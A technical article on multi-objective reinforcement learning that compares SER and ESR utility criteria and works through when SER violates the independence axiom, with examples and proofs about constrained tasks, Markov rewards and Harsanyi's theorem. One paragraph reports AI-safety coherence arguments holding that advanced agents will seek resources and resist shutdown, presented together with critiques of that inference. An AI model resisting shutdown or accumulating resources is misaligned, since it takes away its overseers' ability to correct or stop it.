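# Applying a utility function to expected vector returns: the failure of the independence axiom and what follows from it

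## Vector returns, utility functions and the independence axiom

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies agents with several goals. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it receives a number (the reward) after each action and learns to collect as much reward as it can on average. A multi-objective agent instead receives a list of numbers, one per goal. A driverless taxi, for example, might get one score for safety and another for punctuality. The goals usually conflict, so the designer needs a utility function, a rule that turns the list into a single score.

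When chance affects the results, the designer can average them over many attempts and then apply the utility function to the averages, or apply it to each attempt and then average the scores. The order makes no difference if the utility function is a weighted sum. With other utility functions, the two procedures can favour different behaviour, and the first generally violates the independence axiom, one of four conditions on rational preference in the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Whether this violation is a mistake is disputed. Many decision theorists regard independence as a requirement of consistency, while others, following an argument about fairness that goes back to the economist Peter Diamond, think a sensible decision maker will sometimes violate it. The answer affects what to expect of an agent that violates the axiom, including whether it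 will keep to its own plans and whether someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

### The decision process

Researchers model a task of this kind as a multi-objective Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions the agent can take. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and another distribution gives the probability of each starting state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The model differs from the single-objective case only in its reward function, which *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines as yielding a vector of n numbers, one for each objective.

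A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In its simplest form, it assigns a probability to each action in each state. An agent with a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, whereas one with a stochastic policy randomises. A policy may also depend on the past, for instance on how much reward the agent has collected so far.

Suppose the agent follows a policy through one complete run of the task, an episode. Adding up the discounted reward vectors gives the vector return:

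G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The return G varies from one episode to the next because the environment is random and the policy may be too. Its average, E[G], is also a vector. One vector is clearly better than another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Neither (5,0) nor (0,4) is better in this sense, so ranking them requires a utility function u.

The simplest u is a weighted sum, which suits a mining company that sells two minerals at known prices. Roijers and colleagues use the same company to show why a weighted sum may not be enough. Its owner can send the equipment to a site with only the first mineral, only the second, or a smaller amount of both, and may prefer the mixed site because it serves clients with different interests. Suppose the three sites yield (5,0), (0,4) and (2,2). No pair of positive weights gives (2,2) the highest score. The function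 u(x,y) = √x + √y does, because each further unit of a mineral adds less than the one before. It gives (2,2) a score of 2.83, compared with 2.24 for (5,0) and 2 for (0,4).

### Two places to put the utility function

The field has a name for each order of operations. Scalarised expected returns, or SER, averages first:

SER = u(E[G])

Expected scalarised returns, or ESR, applies the utility function first:

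ESR = E[u(G)]

When u is linear, with a vector of weights w, the two agree, since a weighted sum passes straight through an average:

u(E[G]) = w·E[G] = E[w·G] = E[u(G)]

The middle step fails when u is nonlinear. Let u(x,y) = √x + √y again. Option A always yields (5,0), option B always yields (0,4), and a third option selects A or B by the toss of a fair coin.

| Option | Average return | SER score | ESR score |
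|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 2.236 | 2.236 |
| B | (0, 4) | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Fair coin between A and B | (2.5, 2) | 2.995 | 2.118 |

The two criteria give the same score when no chance is involved. For the coin, SER applies u to the average vector (2.5, 2), which gives √2.5 + √2 ≈ 2.995. ESR averages the two possible scores, √5 and √4, which gives about 2.118. The coin therefore scores halfway between A and B under ESR but higher than both under SER, even though no episode yields anything like (2.5, 2). If u were a sum with equal weights of one half, A would score 2.5, B would score 2, and the coin would score 2.25 under either criterion.

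When the utility function u is concave, meaning it has diminishing returns as the square root does, a policy's SER score is never lower than its ESR score. *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on algorithms for nonlinear objectives, notes that designers who use SER typically choose a concave u because it rewards policies whose expected returns are balanced across the objectives.

Nonlinear utility functions also cause a problem for standard algorithms. These rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a policy into the reward the agent gets now and the value of what follows. Square roots can't be split this way, since √(4 + 5) is 3 but √4 + √5 is about 4.24. The value of a further unit of reward therefore depends on how much the agent already has. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that this rules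 out many existing methods under ESR. A common remedy is to add the running total of rewards to the state, so that the agent can take its past into account.

### When to use which

The usual advice is to use SER when the user's satisfaction comes from the accumulated results of many runs, and ESR when each run matters by itself. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) illustrates the first case with a navigation system that picks a commuter's route every day. The commuter cares little about any one trip but a lot about average travel time over months or years. The standard example of the second case is a patient choosing a treatment. The patient will undergo it once, so a good average across other people doesn't make up for a bad result.

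In the commuter example, SER and ESR give the same answer if the commuter wants only to minimise average travel time, because that average is linear in the daily times. The criteria can differ when utility is nonlinear in travel time, and the employer in Hayes and colleagues' example can make it so. Say that work begins 35 minutes after the commuter leaves home. One route takes 34 minutes every day. Another takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes on the fifth, for an average of 28. If the employer is flexible and minds only whether the commuter is usually on time, the second route is better, and SER captures that. If the employer fines every late arrival and the fine is large enough, the first route is better, and ESR is the appropriate criterion.

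SER is more common than ESR in the research literature. In 2021, Hayes and colleagues described ESR as badly understudied, and Rodriguez-Soto made the same complaint five years later.

A real problem can call for more than one criterion. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a firm that assigns three employees to tasks involving toxic substances. Long-run damage depends on each worker's average exposure over many months, which suits SER. Harm from a month's cumulative dose depends on that particular month's exposure, which suits ESR if a month is one episode. A single day's heavy dose can also injure someone at once, and to account for that, the utility function has to apply at every time step, before any summing. A responsible employer would worry about all three harms together, and Mertens and colleagues argue that no existing criterion can express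 this concern by itself.

### Lotteries and mixtures

To assess whether a criterion is rational, decision theorists ignore states and actions and consider only the outcomes the agent can end up with. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Here the outcomes are vector returns, so every policy gives a lottery, which might yield (5,0) with one probability and (0,4) with another. A guaranteed return is a lottery with one possible outcome.

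For a probability p, the mixture pA + (1−p)C gives the agent lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise. The plus sign combines probabilities, not returns, so half A and half B means a coin toss between (5,0) and (0,4), not a certain (2.5, 2). The theory also assumes that only the final probabilities matter. Suppose one coin toss gives A on heads and leads to a second toss between A and B on tails. This is the same lottery as a three-quarters chance of A and a one-quarter chance of B.

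The agent can often produce these mixtures itself by randomising between policies at the start of an episode. Hayes and colleagues observe that in multi-objective problems, unlike ordinary single-objective ones, a stochastic policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one. The coin toss above is an example when scored under SER.

### The four axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern laid down four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries. For all lotteries A, B and C:

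- Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then for some probability p it is indifferent between B and the mixture pA + (1−p)C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C, for every p above 0 and up to 1.

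*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2023) illustrates independence with snacks. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and is offered a choice between two coins with the same weighting. The first pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the second pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Independence requires the person to choose the first coin, whatever the weighting, because the choice makes no difference on tails and the first coin pays the preferred fruit on heads.

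Stated this way, the axiom looks hard to reject, but many people violate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a version of the best-known case, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. A draw has 100 tickets. One option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble for $2,500. Both options share the prize that changed, so under independence the change should not affect the choice. People who choose this way often stand by their choices even after hearing why they violate the axiom, and decision theorists still disagree about whether the mistake is in the choices or in the axiom.

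Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function v assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average of v. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. The theorem does not specify what the agent wants or how it reaches its decisions. An agent's choices can fit v even if the agent does not compute or represent v.

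ESR has exactly this form. With vector returns as the outcomes and v = u, it ranks policies by their expected utility, E[u(G)], so all four axioms hold. SER also assigns every lottery a number, so it satisfies completeness and transitivity, and it satisfies continuity if u is continuous. But SER violates independence, as the coin toss between A and B suggests.

### Why ask this of an artificial agent

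Part of the interest comes from Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, a long-standing idea in reinforcement learning that every goal comes down to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If it is right, explicit vectors of objectives are at most a convenience. Bowling and colleagues worked out what the hypothesis presupposes. Given the four axioms, one can always define a suitable reward as the change in utility at each step, though this reward may depend on the agent's whole history. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom, about how preferences carry over time. An ESR agent can therefore have many objectives and still count as a maximiser of one scalar quantity, provided it keeps track of the rewards it has collected. An SER agent with a nonlinear u generally cannot be described this way.

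People in AI safety also use the theorem to predict how advanced AI will behave, in what they call coherence arguments. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* reconstructs the reasoning. An agent that does not behave as an expected utility maximiser will sometimes choose a course of action that is worse by its own standards than another it could have taken. Sufficiently advanced agents will not do that, so they will maximise expected utility, and many writers go on to infer that they will seek resources and resist shutdown. The essay argues that the theorem does not support the first premise, because it contains nothing about losses or exploitation. Deriving a warning about losses from the axioms takes a separate argument, usually a money pump, with its own assumptions. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes more moderately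 that the arguments do not show that advanced systems must satisfy the axioms, but do suggest some pressure in that direction.

Researchers have started looking for that pressure in language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of pairwise choices by 23 models, a single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on all four axioms and found that models that reason at length before answering satisfy them more often. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes penalising violations of such axioms during training, but warns that a model could pass every test of coherence and still have terrible objectives.

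None of this evidence settles how an agent with the SER criterion will behave. Maximising u(E[G]) can itself require violating independence, so an agent that gets better at it will violate the axiom more reliably.

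## How utility of expected returns breaks independence

### A reversal in the running example

With u(x,y) = √x + √y, an SER agent prefers option A, which always yields (5,0), to option B, which always yields (0,4). If the agent satisfied independence, it would still prefer A's mixture to B's when both options are mixed with any third lottery C in the same proportion. Let C also always yield (5,0), and let each mixture give C a probability of one half. Mixing A with C changes nothing, because both yield (5,0). Mixing B with C gives equal chances of (0,4) and (5,0).

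| Lottery | Average return | SER score | ESR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 2.236 | 2.236 |
| B | (0, 4) | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Half A, half C | (5, 0) | 2.236 | 2.236 |
| Half B, half C | (2.5, 2) | 2.995 | 2.118 |

Under SER, A beats B, but the mixture containing B beats the mixture containing A because of diminishing returns. The half chance of C already contributes 2.5 to the average for the first objective and nothing to the second. Using A for the other half raises the first average from 2.5 to 5, which adds about 0.65 to the score, while using B raises the second average from 0 to 2, which adds about 1.41. The value of B therefore depends on C, even though the agent never receives both in the same episode.

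The reversal also occurs when C differs from A. If C is (3,0) and the coin is fair, the mixture with A scores 2 and the mixture with B scores 2.64. Biased coins can produce it too. With C = (5,0), a mixture that gives B a probability of p scores √(5(1−p)) + 2√p, which is above √5 for every p between 0 and 80/81. Some choices of C, such as (0,0), preserve the order, but the axiom covers every C, so a single reversal violates it.

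ESR can't produce a reversal, because E[u(G)] is linear in the probabilities. The ESR score of pA + (1−p)C is p times A's score plus (1−p) times C's score. When the agent compares this with pB + (1−p)C, the terms for C cancel, leaving p times the difference between A's and B's scores. In the table, the difference shrinks from 0.236 to 0.118 but stays positive.

### Which utility functions cause the violation

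SER can violate only two of the four axioms, continuity and independence, and it satisfies continuity if u is continuous. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C, and write a, b and c for their average returns. The mixture pA + (1−p)C has the average return pa + (1−p)c. As p rises from 0 to 1, this average moves along the straight line from c to a, and its utility changes continuously from u(c) to u(a). Since u(b) lies between these two values, the mixture's utility equals u(b) for some p, and the agent is then indifferent between the mixture and B.

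If u has a jump, there may be no optimal policy. Rodriguez-Soto considers the function x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 whenever x is above zero, in a task with two actions that yield (1,0) and (0,1). An agent that takes the first action with probability p scores 2 − p/2 if p is positive, but only 1 if p is zero. Any positive p can be improved by making it smaller, but zero itself scores worse, so no policy is best. The same function violates the continuity axiom. It gives (1,0) a score of 1.5, (0,1.2) a score of 1.2 and (0,1) a score of 1, yet no mixture of (1,0) and (0,1) scores 1.2.

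If u is continuous, independence is the only axiom that SER can violate. Let K be the set of average returns the agent can attain. K contains the line segment between any two of its points, because the agent can randomise at the start of an episode. SER satisfies independence if and only if, on K, u is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum of the return's components.

Independence holds if u(x) = h(g(x)), where g is affine and h is strictly increasing. Since h preserves order, the agent ranks lotteries by g(E[G]), which equals E[g(G)] because g is affine. The agent therefore chooses exactly as an expected utility maximiser with utility function g would, and so satisfies independence.

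The other direction takes a few more steps:

1. Suppose SER satisfies independence. The other three axioms hold too, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies a score W that ranks lotteries as SER does and is linear in probabilities.
2. SER gives the same score to any two lotteries with the same average return. The agent is indifferent between them, so W must be equal for them as well. W therefore depends on a lottery only through its average return, and we can write it as w(E[G]).
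3. Mix two lotteries whose averages are a and b. The mixture has the average pa + (1−p)b, and its W score is the same mixture of the two W scores. Hence w(pa + (1−p)b) = p·w(a) + (1−p)·w(b).
4. A function with this property for all a, b and p is affine.
5. On K, u and w put average returns in the same order, so u is a strictly increasing function of w.

In a random environment, the agent may be unable to produce every lottery over outcomes. The argument still works because it only requires that the agent be able to mix the lotteries it can produce.

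With two objectives, we can draw a line through all the average returns that share a score, like a contour line on a map. Independence requires these lines to be straight and parallel throughout the region the agent can reach. The lines of √x + √y are curved, so this function violates independence. The lines of exp(x + y) are straight and parallel because the score depends only on x + y, so this function satisfies independence even though it is nonlinear. Rodriguez-Soto gives another example, which takes the exponential of 2x − y + 5 and then adds a continuous staircase function that is not differentiable at some points. He proves that for every function in this class, some deterministic policy is optimal under SER from every state.

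That guarantee does not carry over to ESR. SER depends only on the order of the scores, but ESR also depends on their spacing, so an increasing transformation can change the agent's attitude to risk. With exp(x+y) again as the utility function, a certain return of (1.5, 1.5) scores 20.1 under SER, and a fair coin between (0,0) and (2,2) scores 7.4. Under ESR the certain return still scores 20.1, but the coin scores 27.8 and is preferred.

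The restriction to K also matters. If the only options are (1,1), (4,4) and mixtures of them, the two objectives always rise together, and √x + √y ranks these averages as x + y does. An agent with these options never violates independence, although the same agent would if it could choose between (5,0) and (0,4). With a single objective, independence holds for every continuous, strictly increasing u, because SER then maximises the expected return.

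### The preference for randomising

In the running example, a fair coin toss between A and B scores higher than either option alone, and a biased coin scores slightly higher still. If the agent chooses B with probability 4/9 and A with probability 5/9, the average return is (25/9, 16/9) and the score is 5/3 + 4/3 = 3, the highest possible for any mixture of A and B. The mining company's mixed site, which yields (2,2), scores only 2.83.

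An ESR agent never prefers a lottery to all of its components, because the lottery's score is an average of the components' scores and can't exceed the largest of them. At most, the lottery ties with its best component, and the agent is then indifferent between the two.

Under SER, the preference for randomising appears most readily when u is strictly concave, so that for different averages a and b,

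u(pa + (1−p)b) > p·u(a) + (1−p)·u(b).

If two options have different average returns but equal scores, every mixture of them beats both. If the scores differ, whether any mixture beats both depends on the numbers. Suppose the mixed mine yielded (3,3) instead of (2,2). It would score 3.46, and no mixture of the three sites would do better, so the company would choose it without randomising. In general, when u is strictly concave, K contains a single best average return. The agent strictly prefers to randomise only when no pure option has that average.

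*AETDICE* gives an example with three actions, in which u is the sum of the logarithms of the returns. Under SER, the first and third actions score log 9 each and the second scores log 16, but a fair coin flip between the first and third scores log 25. Under ESR, the second action is best, because the coin flip scores only log 9. Learning is also harder under SER, because how much an action adds to the score depends on the average return of the whole policy. An algorithm therefore can't improve the policy one state at a time, as standard methods do, and must adjust the action probabilities together.

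Strict concavity is sufficient for this behaviour but not necessary. The function min(x,y) is not strictly concave, yet A and B each score 0 under it and the fair coin scores 2. Raising √x + √y to the fourth power makes it non-concave but leaves its SER ranking unchanged, so the agent randomises as before.

A utility function can also violate independence when the agent never prefers to randomise. An agent with utility x² + y² dislikes mixtures, scoring A at 25, B at 16 and the fair coin at only 10.25. It prefers A to B, but mixing each half and half with B turns A into the coin and leaves B unchanged, so the preference reverses. The same happens to an agent that divides average output by average fuel use. It prefers (4,2), with a ratio of 2, to (9,6), with a ratio of 1.5. If each option is mixed equally with (0,6), the ratios become 0.5 and 0.75, and the order reverses. A mixture's ratio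 always lies between those of its components, so randomising never beats the better one. The lines of equal score are straight, but they fan out from the origin instead of running parallel.

### Limits on an average

Many designers want an agent to maximize one objective while keeping another at or above some limit. If both the goal and the limit concern expected totals, researchers call the task a constrained Markov decision process. This is a form of SER because only the expected totals matter. Let x be the expected total for the first objective and y the expected total for the second. When the limit is zero, the utility function equals x if y is at least zero and a very low number otherwise.

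Bowling and colleagues use such a task to show how constraints can break independence. The agent goes left or right twice, so there are four possible histories. It prefers a fair coin flip between right-left and right-right, which meets the constraint, to left-left, which does not. When each option is mixed equally with right-right, both mixtures meet the constraint, and the agent prefers the one containing left-left because it earns more of the main reward.

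The same thing happens with three certain returns, D = (1,0), E = (3,−1) and F = (0,2). The agent must maximise the average of the first number while keeping the average of the second at zero or above. It prefers D to E, because E breaks the limit. Mixing each half and half with F gives averages of (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 0.5). F's surplus in the second number offsets E's shortfall, so both mixtures are within the limit, and the agent prefers the one containing E because its first average is three times as high. This reversal occurs as long as E's probability is no more than two-thirds. Above that, the mixture of E and F breaks the limit too, and the agent prefers the mixture containing D.

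The constraint also makes the agent prefer to randomise. The best pure option is D, which gives 1 unit of the first objective. An agent that chooses E with probability two-thirds and F otherwise averages (2, 0), which doubles the first objective and just meets the constraint, but two-thirds of its episodes end with the second objective at −1.

Replacing the limit with a penalty and maximising x + λy for some weight λ satisfies independence, because the objective is linear, but no choice of λ singles out the right lottery. D always scores 1, E scores 3 − λ and F scores 2λ. If λ is below 1, the agent chooses E every time and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it chooses F every time and gets nothing on the first objective. At λ = 1, E and F tie, along with every mixture of them, including those that break the limit.

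Constrained tasks also violate continuity. The agent prefers D to F and F to E, so continuity requires some mixture of D and E to be exactly as good as F. No such mixture exists, because any chance of E makes the average on the second objective negative and the mixture therefore worse than F.

Independence survives when the agent gives one objective absolute priority. Under such a lexicographic rule, the agent compares the averages on the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Mixing two options with the same C multiplies the difference between their averages by p, so every entry of the difference keeps its sign and the comparison doesn't change. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily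 continuity, they correspond to vectors of expected utility that the agent compares lexicographically. Lexicographic rules fall outside the condition derived above because no single real-valued u can represent them.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under a discounting condition, a finite lexicographic task always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. A constrained task may have no such policy, and its optimal policy may have to randomise. They attribute this difference to independence, since both kinds of task violate continuity but only constrained tasks violate independence.

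### What a single reward can express

Ordinary reinforcement learning also cannot reproduce a ranking of policies that violates independence. It maximises the expected total of a scalar Markov reward, which is a single number that depends only on the latest step. This expected total is linear in the probabilities of the possible episodes, so any ranking based on it satisfies the axiom.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a precise version of this limit. They define an objective as any rule that ranks policies using only their expected returns, which covers SER and lexicographic rules but not ESR with a nonlinear u. A scalar reward expresses the objective if it ranks all policies in the same order, in the same environment and with the same discount factor. They prove that if any scalar Markov reward can do this, then some weighted sum of the original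 rewards can. The objective must therefore rank policies by a weighted sum of expected returns, perhaps after a strictly monotonic transformation. (The result resembles John Harsanyi's theorem about combining people's utilities, which the next section discusses.)

This is the same class of functions that satisfies the independence condition. For SER with a continuous u, independence holds in a given environment if and only if an equivalent scalar Markov reward exists.

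Even when the designer only wants the best policy, the scalar reward should match the whole ranking, because a test that checks only the best policy is too easy to pass. Skalse and Abate show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some scalar reward. They also point out that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

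A scalar reward can express several familiar objectives only in degenerate cases. It can express maximising the lowest of the expected returns only if the same reward has the lowest expected return under every policy. It can express the constrained objective only if every policy meets the limit, no policy exceeds it, or the two rewards rank policies identically. Lexicographic objectives satisfy independence, but a scalar reward generally can't express them either, because they violate continuity.

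Skalse and Abate's informal explanation of the result fits ESR better than SER. They suggest that an agent maximising its lowest return may need to remember how much of each reward it has collected, whereas an agent maximising a scalar Markov reward never needs memory. But their definition takes the minimum of the expected returns, which is SER. Rodriguez-Soto proves that in a finite environment, for any policy with memory, some policy without memory has the same expected returns, so an SER agent can do equally well by randomising in each state. The theorem still holds, but the obstacle is that the objective is nonlinear in probabilities, not that the agent needs memory.

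A Markov reward often cannot express an ESR objective because it cannot depend on the rewards received so far. Skalse and Abate's second theorem concerns whether one Markov reward can produce a transformed version of another reward's returns. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the new returns must rank all conceivable episodes in the same order, the transformation can change only the zero point and unit. This rules out logarithms, square roots and other standard models of risk aversion. A designer who knows the environment can sometimes get around the theorem, for instance if the agent can reach each state by only one route. More generally, adding the running total of rewards to the state solves the problem for ESR. It does not help with SER, because even a reward that depends on the entire history has an expected total that is linear in the probabilities of episodes.

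Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. Their "inner" multi-objective reinforcement learning is ESR, and their "outer" version is SER. They let the designer choose the rewards as well as the function, and ask which rankings of policies each method can then produce.

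With that freedom, ESR can express the average of any function of the agent's trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions. A single reward is enough if the designer chooses it so that no two trajectories have the same total, because the utility function can then assign each total the value its trajectory should have. SER can express all of these rankings and others. The designer creates a separate reward for every possible transition, so the expected returns measure how often the policy makes each one, with later transitions counting for less. For policies without memory, these frequencies determine the probabilities of all trajectories, so u can be any function of those probabilities.

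This does not mean that SER is more expressive for a given list of objectives. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions would need 400 rewards, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The result also depends on leaving out policies with memory. Suppose an agent makes two moves, each left or right, and gets (1,0) for each left and (0,1) for each right, without discounting. One policy tosses a coin to choose between left-left and right-right, and another tosses a coin to choose between left-right and right-left. Both have an average return of (1,1), so SER scores them equally whatever u is. With u(x,y) = √x + √y, ESR gives the first policy √2 and the second 2.

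Subramani and colleagues also describe an SER objective that no function of trajectories can express, even with a single reward. The agent should make a particular trajectory happen with probability at least one half, and a higher probability is no better. If the agent instead maximized the expected value of a function that rewards the trajectory, it would make the probability as high as possible. The objective violates independence because the agent prefers certain success to certain failure, but when each is mixed equally with certain success, it is indifferent between the two mixtures, since both succeed with probability at least one half.

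When only finitely many trajectories are possible, a ranking of lotteries over them must violate at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if it can't be expressed as the expected value of a function of trajectories. Subramani and colleagues do not decide whether this is a reason to doubt the objectives or the axioms.

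## The case for applying utility to each episode

Anyone who accepts the independence axiom will see the reversal in the running example as a flaw in SER, and ESR as the obvious fix. The main argument for this view is that only one of a lottery's possible outcomes happens.

### Only one outcome happens

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never listed independence explicitly. It was implicit in their mathematics, which applied probabilities to whole classes of equally good lotteries, and economists made it explicit around 1950. But *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* finds part of the argument for it already in von Neumann and Morgenstern's work. They stressed that the alternatives in a lottery are mutually exclusive, so neither can complement the other. Left shoes complement right shoes because someone with plenty of one gets more use out of the other, but only if the person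 has both. Paul Samuelson, who had hesitated over the axiom, wrote in 1952 that brooding over the "magic words" *mutually exclusive* had convinced him there was much to be said for it.

The objection to SER is that it can value a policy for a combination of returns that no single episode delivers. Suppose a coin toss pays either four left shoes or four right shoes, and utility is the number of complete pairs, u(x,y) = min(x,y), where x is the number of left shoes and y the number of right shoes. The average is (2,2), so SER values the toss at two pairs, although it can never produce even one. ESR values it at zero. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) make the general point in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* that a policy can be optimal under SER and still score zero under ESR, if it does well on one objective or the other but never on both in the same episode.

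Independence allows goods to complement each other within an outcome. HET Website's *The Early Debates* illustrates this with two travel agencies. One offers a chance of a ticket to Paris, the other offers the same chance of a ticket to London, and both give London theatre vouchers to customers who don't get a ticket. The vouchers would go well with a London ticket, but nobody gets both, so a customer who prefers Paris should still go to the Paris agency. Similarly, ESR lets u take any shape, as long as it applies to returns the agent gets in the same episode.

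In the reversal, a coin toss decides whether the agent gets its pick, A or B, or gets C instead. The pick matters only if the agent gets it, and in that case the agent would rather have A, yet under SER it picks B. Since A and C are both (5,0), picking A would guarantee (5,0), but the agent chooses a toss between (5,0) and B, which it likes less. By contrast, the businessman in Leonard Savage's example would want to buy a property if the Republicans won the next election, and also if the Democrats won, so he buys it without waiting for the result.

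Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, interprets independence to mean that once chance has settled on one branch of a lottery, what the other branches held should not affect the agent's preferences. Pitis also raises the objection that people often consider what might have happened when they judge how things went. The argument must therefore also assume that the vector return contains everything that matters about an episode. If a near miss or an unfair draw matters too, two episodes with the same return may not be equally good.

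Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning mostly defend ESR on practical grounds. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) describes a municipality that must back up its solar farms with either a gas plant or batteries. It will build only once, so good and bad results cannot even out over repeated decisions. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) gives rescue robots, government budgets and the response to climate change as further examples.

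This practical case is weaker than the argument from independence. It supports ESR only when each episode matters by itself and gives no reason to reject SER otherwise, whereas the axiom rules out SER with a genuinely nonlinear u in every setting.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument so far concerns chance and does not limit how an agent may combine its objectives. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi added one condition on how to combine them and reached a much stronger conclusion. He was writing about society, so the parties were people rather than objectives. Suppose that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the overall ranking does too. Suppose also that the overall ranking satisfies ex ante Pareto, which means that a lottery with higher expected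 utility for everyone is better overall. Then the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities.

The same mathematics applies to an agent with several objectives. By the theorem, if the ranking of lotteries under each objective follows that objective's expected return, the agent's overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of those expected returns. Pitis, who states the theorem for reinforcement-learning agents, notes that the weights must be the same in every state and under every policy.

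Versions of the theorem use Pareto conditions of different strengths. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, proves that a weighted sum requires only indifference, meaning that two lotteries must be equally good overall if they are equally good for each party. Under this condition alone, some weights may be negative. A designer can choose positive weights for everyone if and only if the overall ranking also favours any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

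The form of ex ante Pareto used here applies only when every expectation is higher, and it generally implies the indifference condition. Suppose two lotteries had equal expectations for every objective, but one was better overall. Mixing the worse one with a small chance of something with a higher expectation for every objective would raise all its expectations above the other's. If that chance were small enough, the mixture would still be worse overall, which would violate ex ante Pareto.

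*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an intuitive proof about dividing fruit between two people, Ann and Bob. The same proof works for two objectives. Let w(x,y) be the overall value of an outcome, with w(0,0) = 0.

1. One coin toss pays (5,4) or (0,0), and another pays (5,0) or (0,4). In both, the first objective has an even chance of 5 and the second an even chance of 4. By ex ante Pareto, the tosses are equally good.
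2. Since the overall ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the value of each toss is the average value of its outcomes. Hence w(5,4) = w(5,0) + w(0,4). The same goes for any other pair of amounts, so the value of an outcome is the sum of a part for each objective.
3. A certain (2.5,0) and a coin toss between (5,0) and (0,0) also give each objective the same expectation, so w(2.5,0) is half of w(5,0). Repeating this with other amounts and probabilities shows that w(x,0) is proportional to x, and likewise that w(0,y) is proportional to y.
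4. Therefore w(x,y) = ax + by for some weights a and b.

Nonlinear criteria fail at different steps of this proof. With u(x,y) = √x + √y, the two tosses in step 1 are equally good under ESR, since both score 2.118. ESR fails at step 3, where the certain 2.5 scores 1.58 and the gamble scores 1.12. With min(x,y), ESR fails at step 1, because the first toss scores 2 and the second scores 0. SER satisfies every indifference in steps 1 and 3, whatever u is, because it depends only on averages. With the square-root utility, it fails at step 2, because the toss between (5,4) and (0,0) scores 2.995, while its outcomes' scores average 2.118.

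### What each criterion gives up

The theorem leaves a designer with three choices, assuming u increases with every objective and the agent has a wide enough range of options.

| Criterion | Independence | Ex ante Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| ESR with nonlinear u | Keeps it | Gives it up |
| SER with nonlinear u | Gives it up | Keeps it |
| Weighted sum with positive weights | Keeps it | Keeps it |

SER satisfies ex ante Pareto because u rises whenever every objective's average rises. In the SER row, "nonlinear" excludes functions such as exp(x + y), which rank averages exactly as a weighted sum does. Under ESR, exp(x + y) violates ex ante Pareto because it can favour a gamble that lowers every objective's average.

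All three positions have defenders. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers and economists, among them Wlodek Rabinowicz and Matthew Adler, who accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes but reject it for risky ones. Others, such as Diamond, reject independence for social choices. Harsanyi replied that people acting for others should meet higher standards of rationality. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what a powerful AI should maximise, keeps both principles. It advises dropping any extra term for equality, arguing that intuitions about how to distribute good things may be a poor guide to distributing utility.

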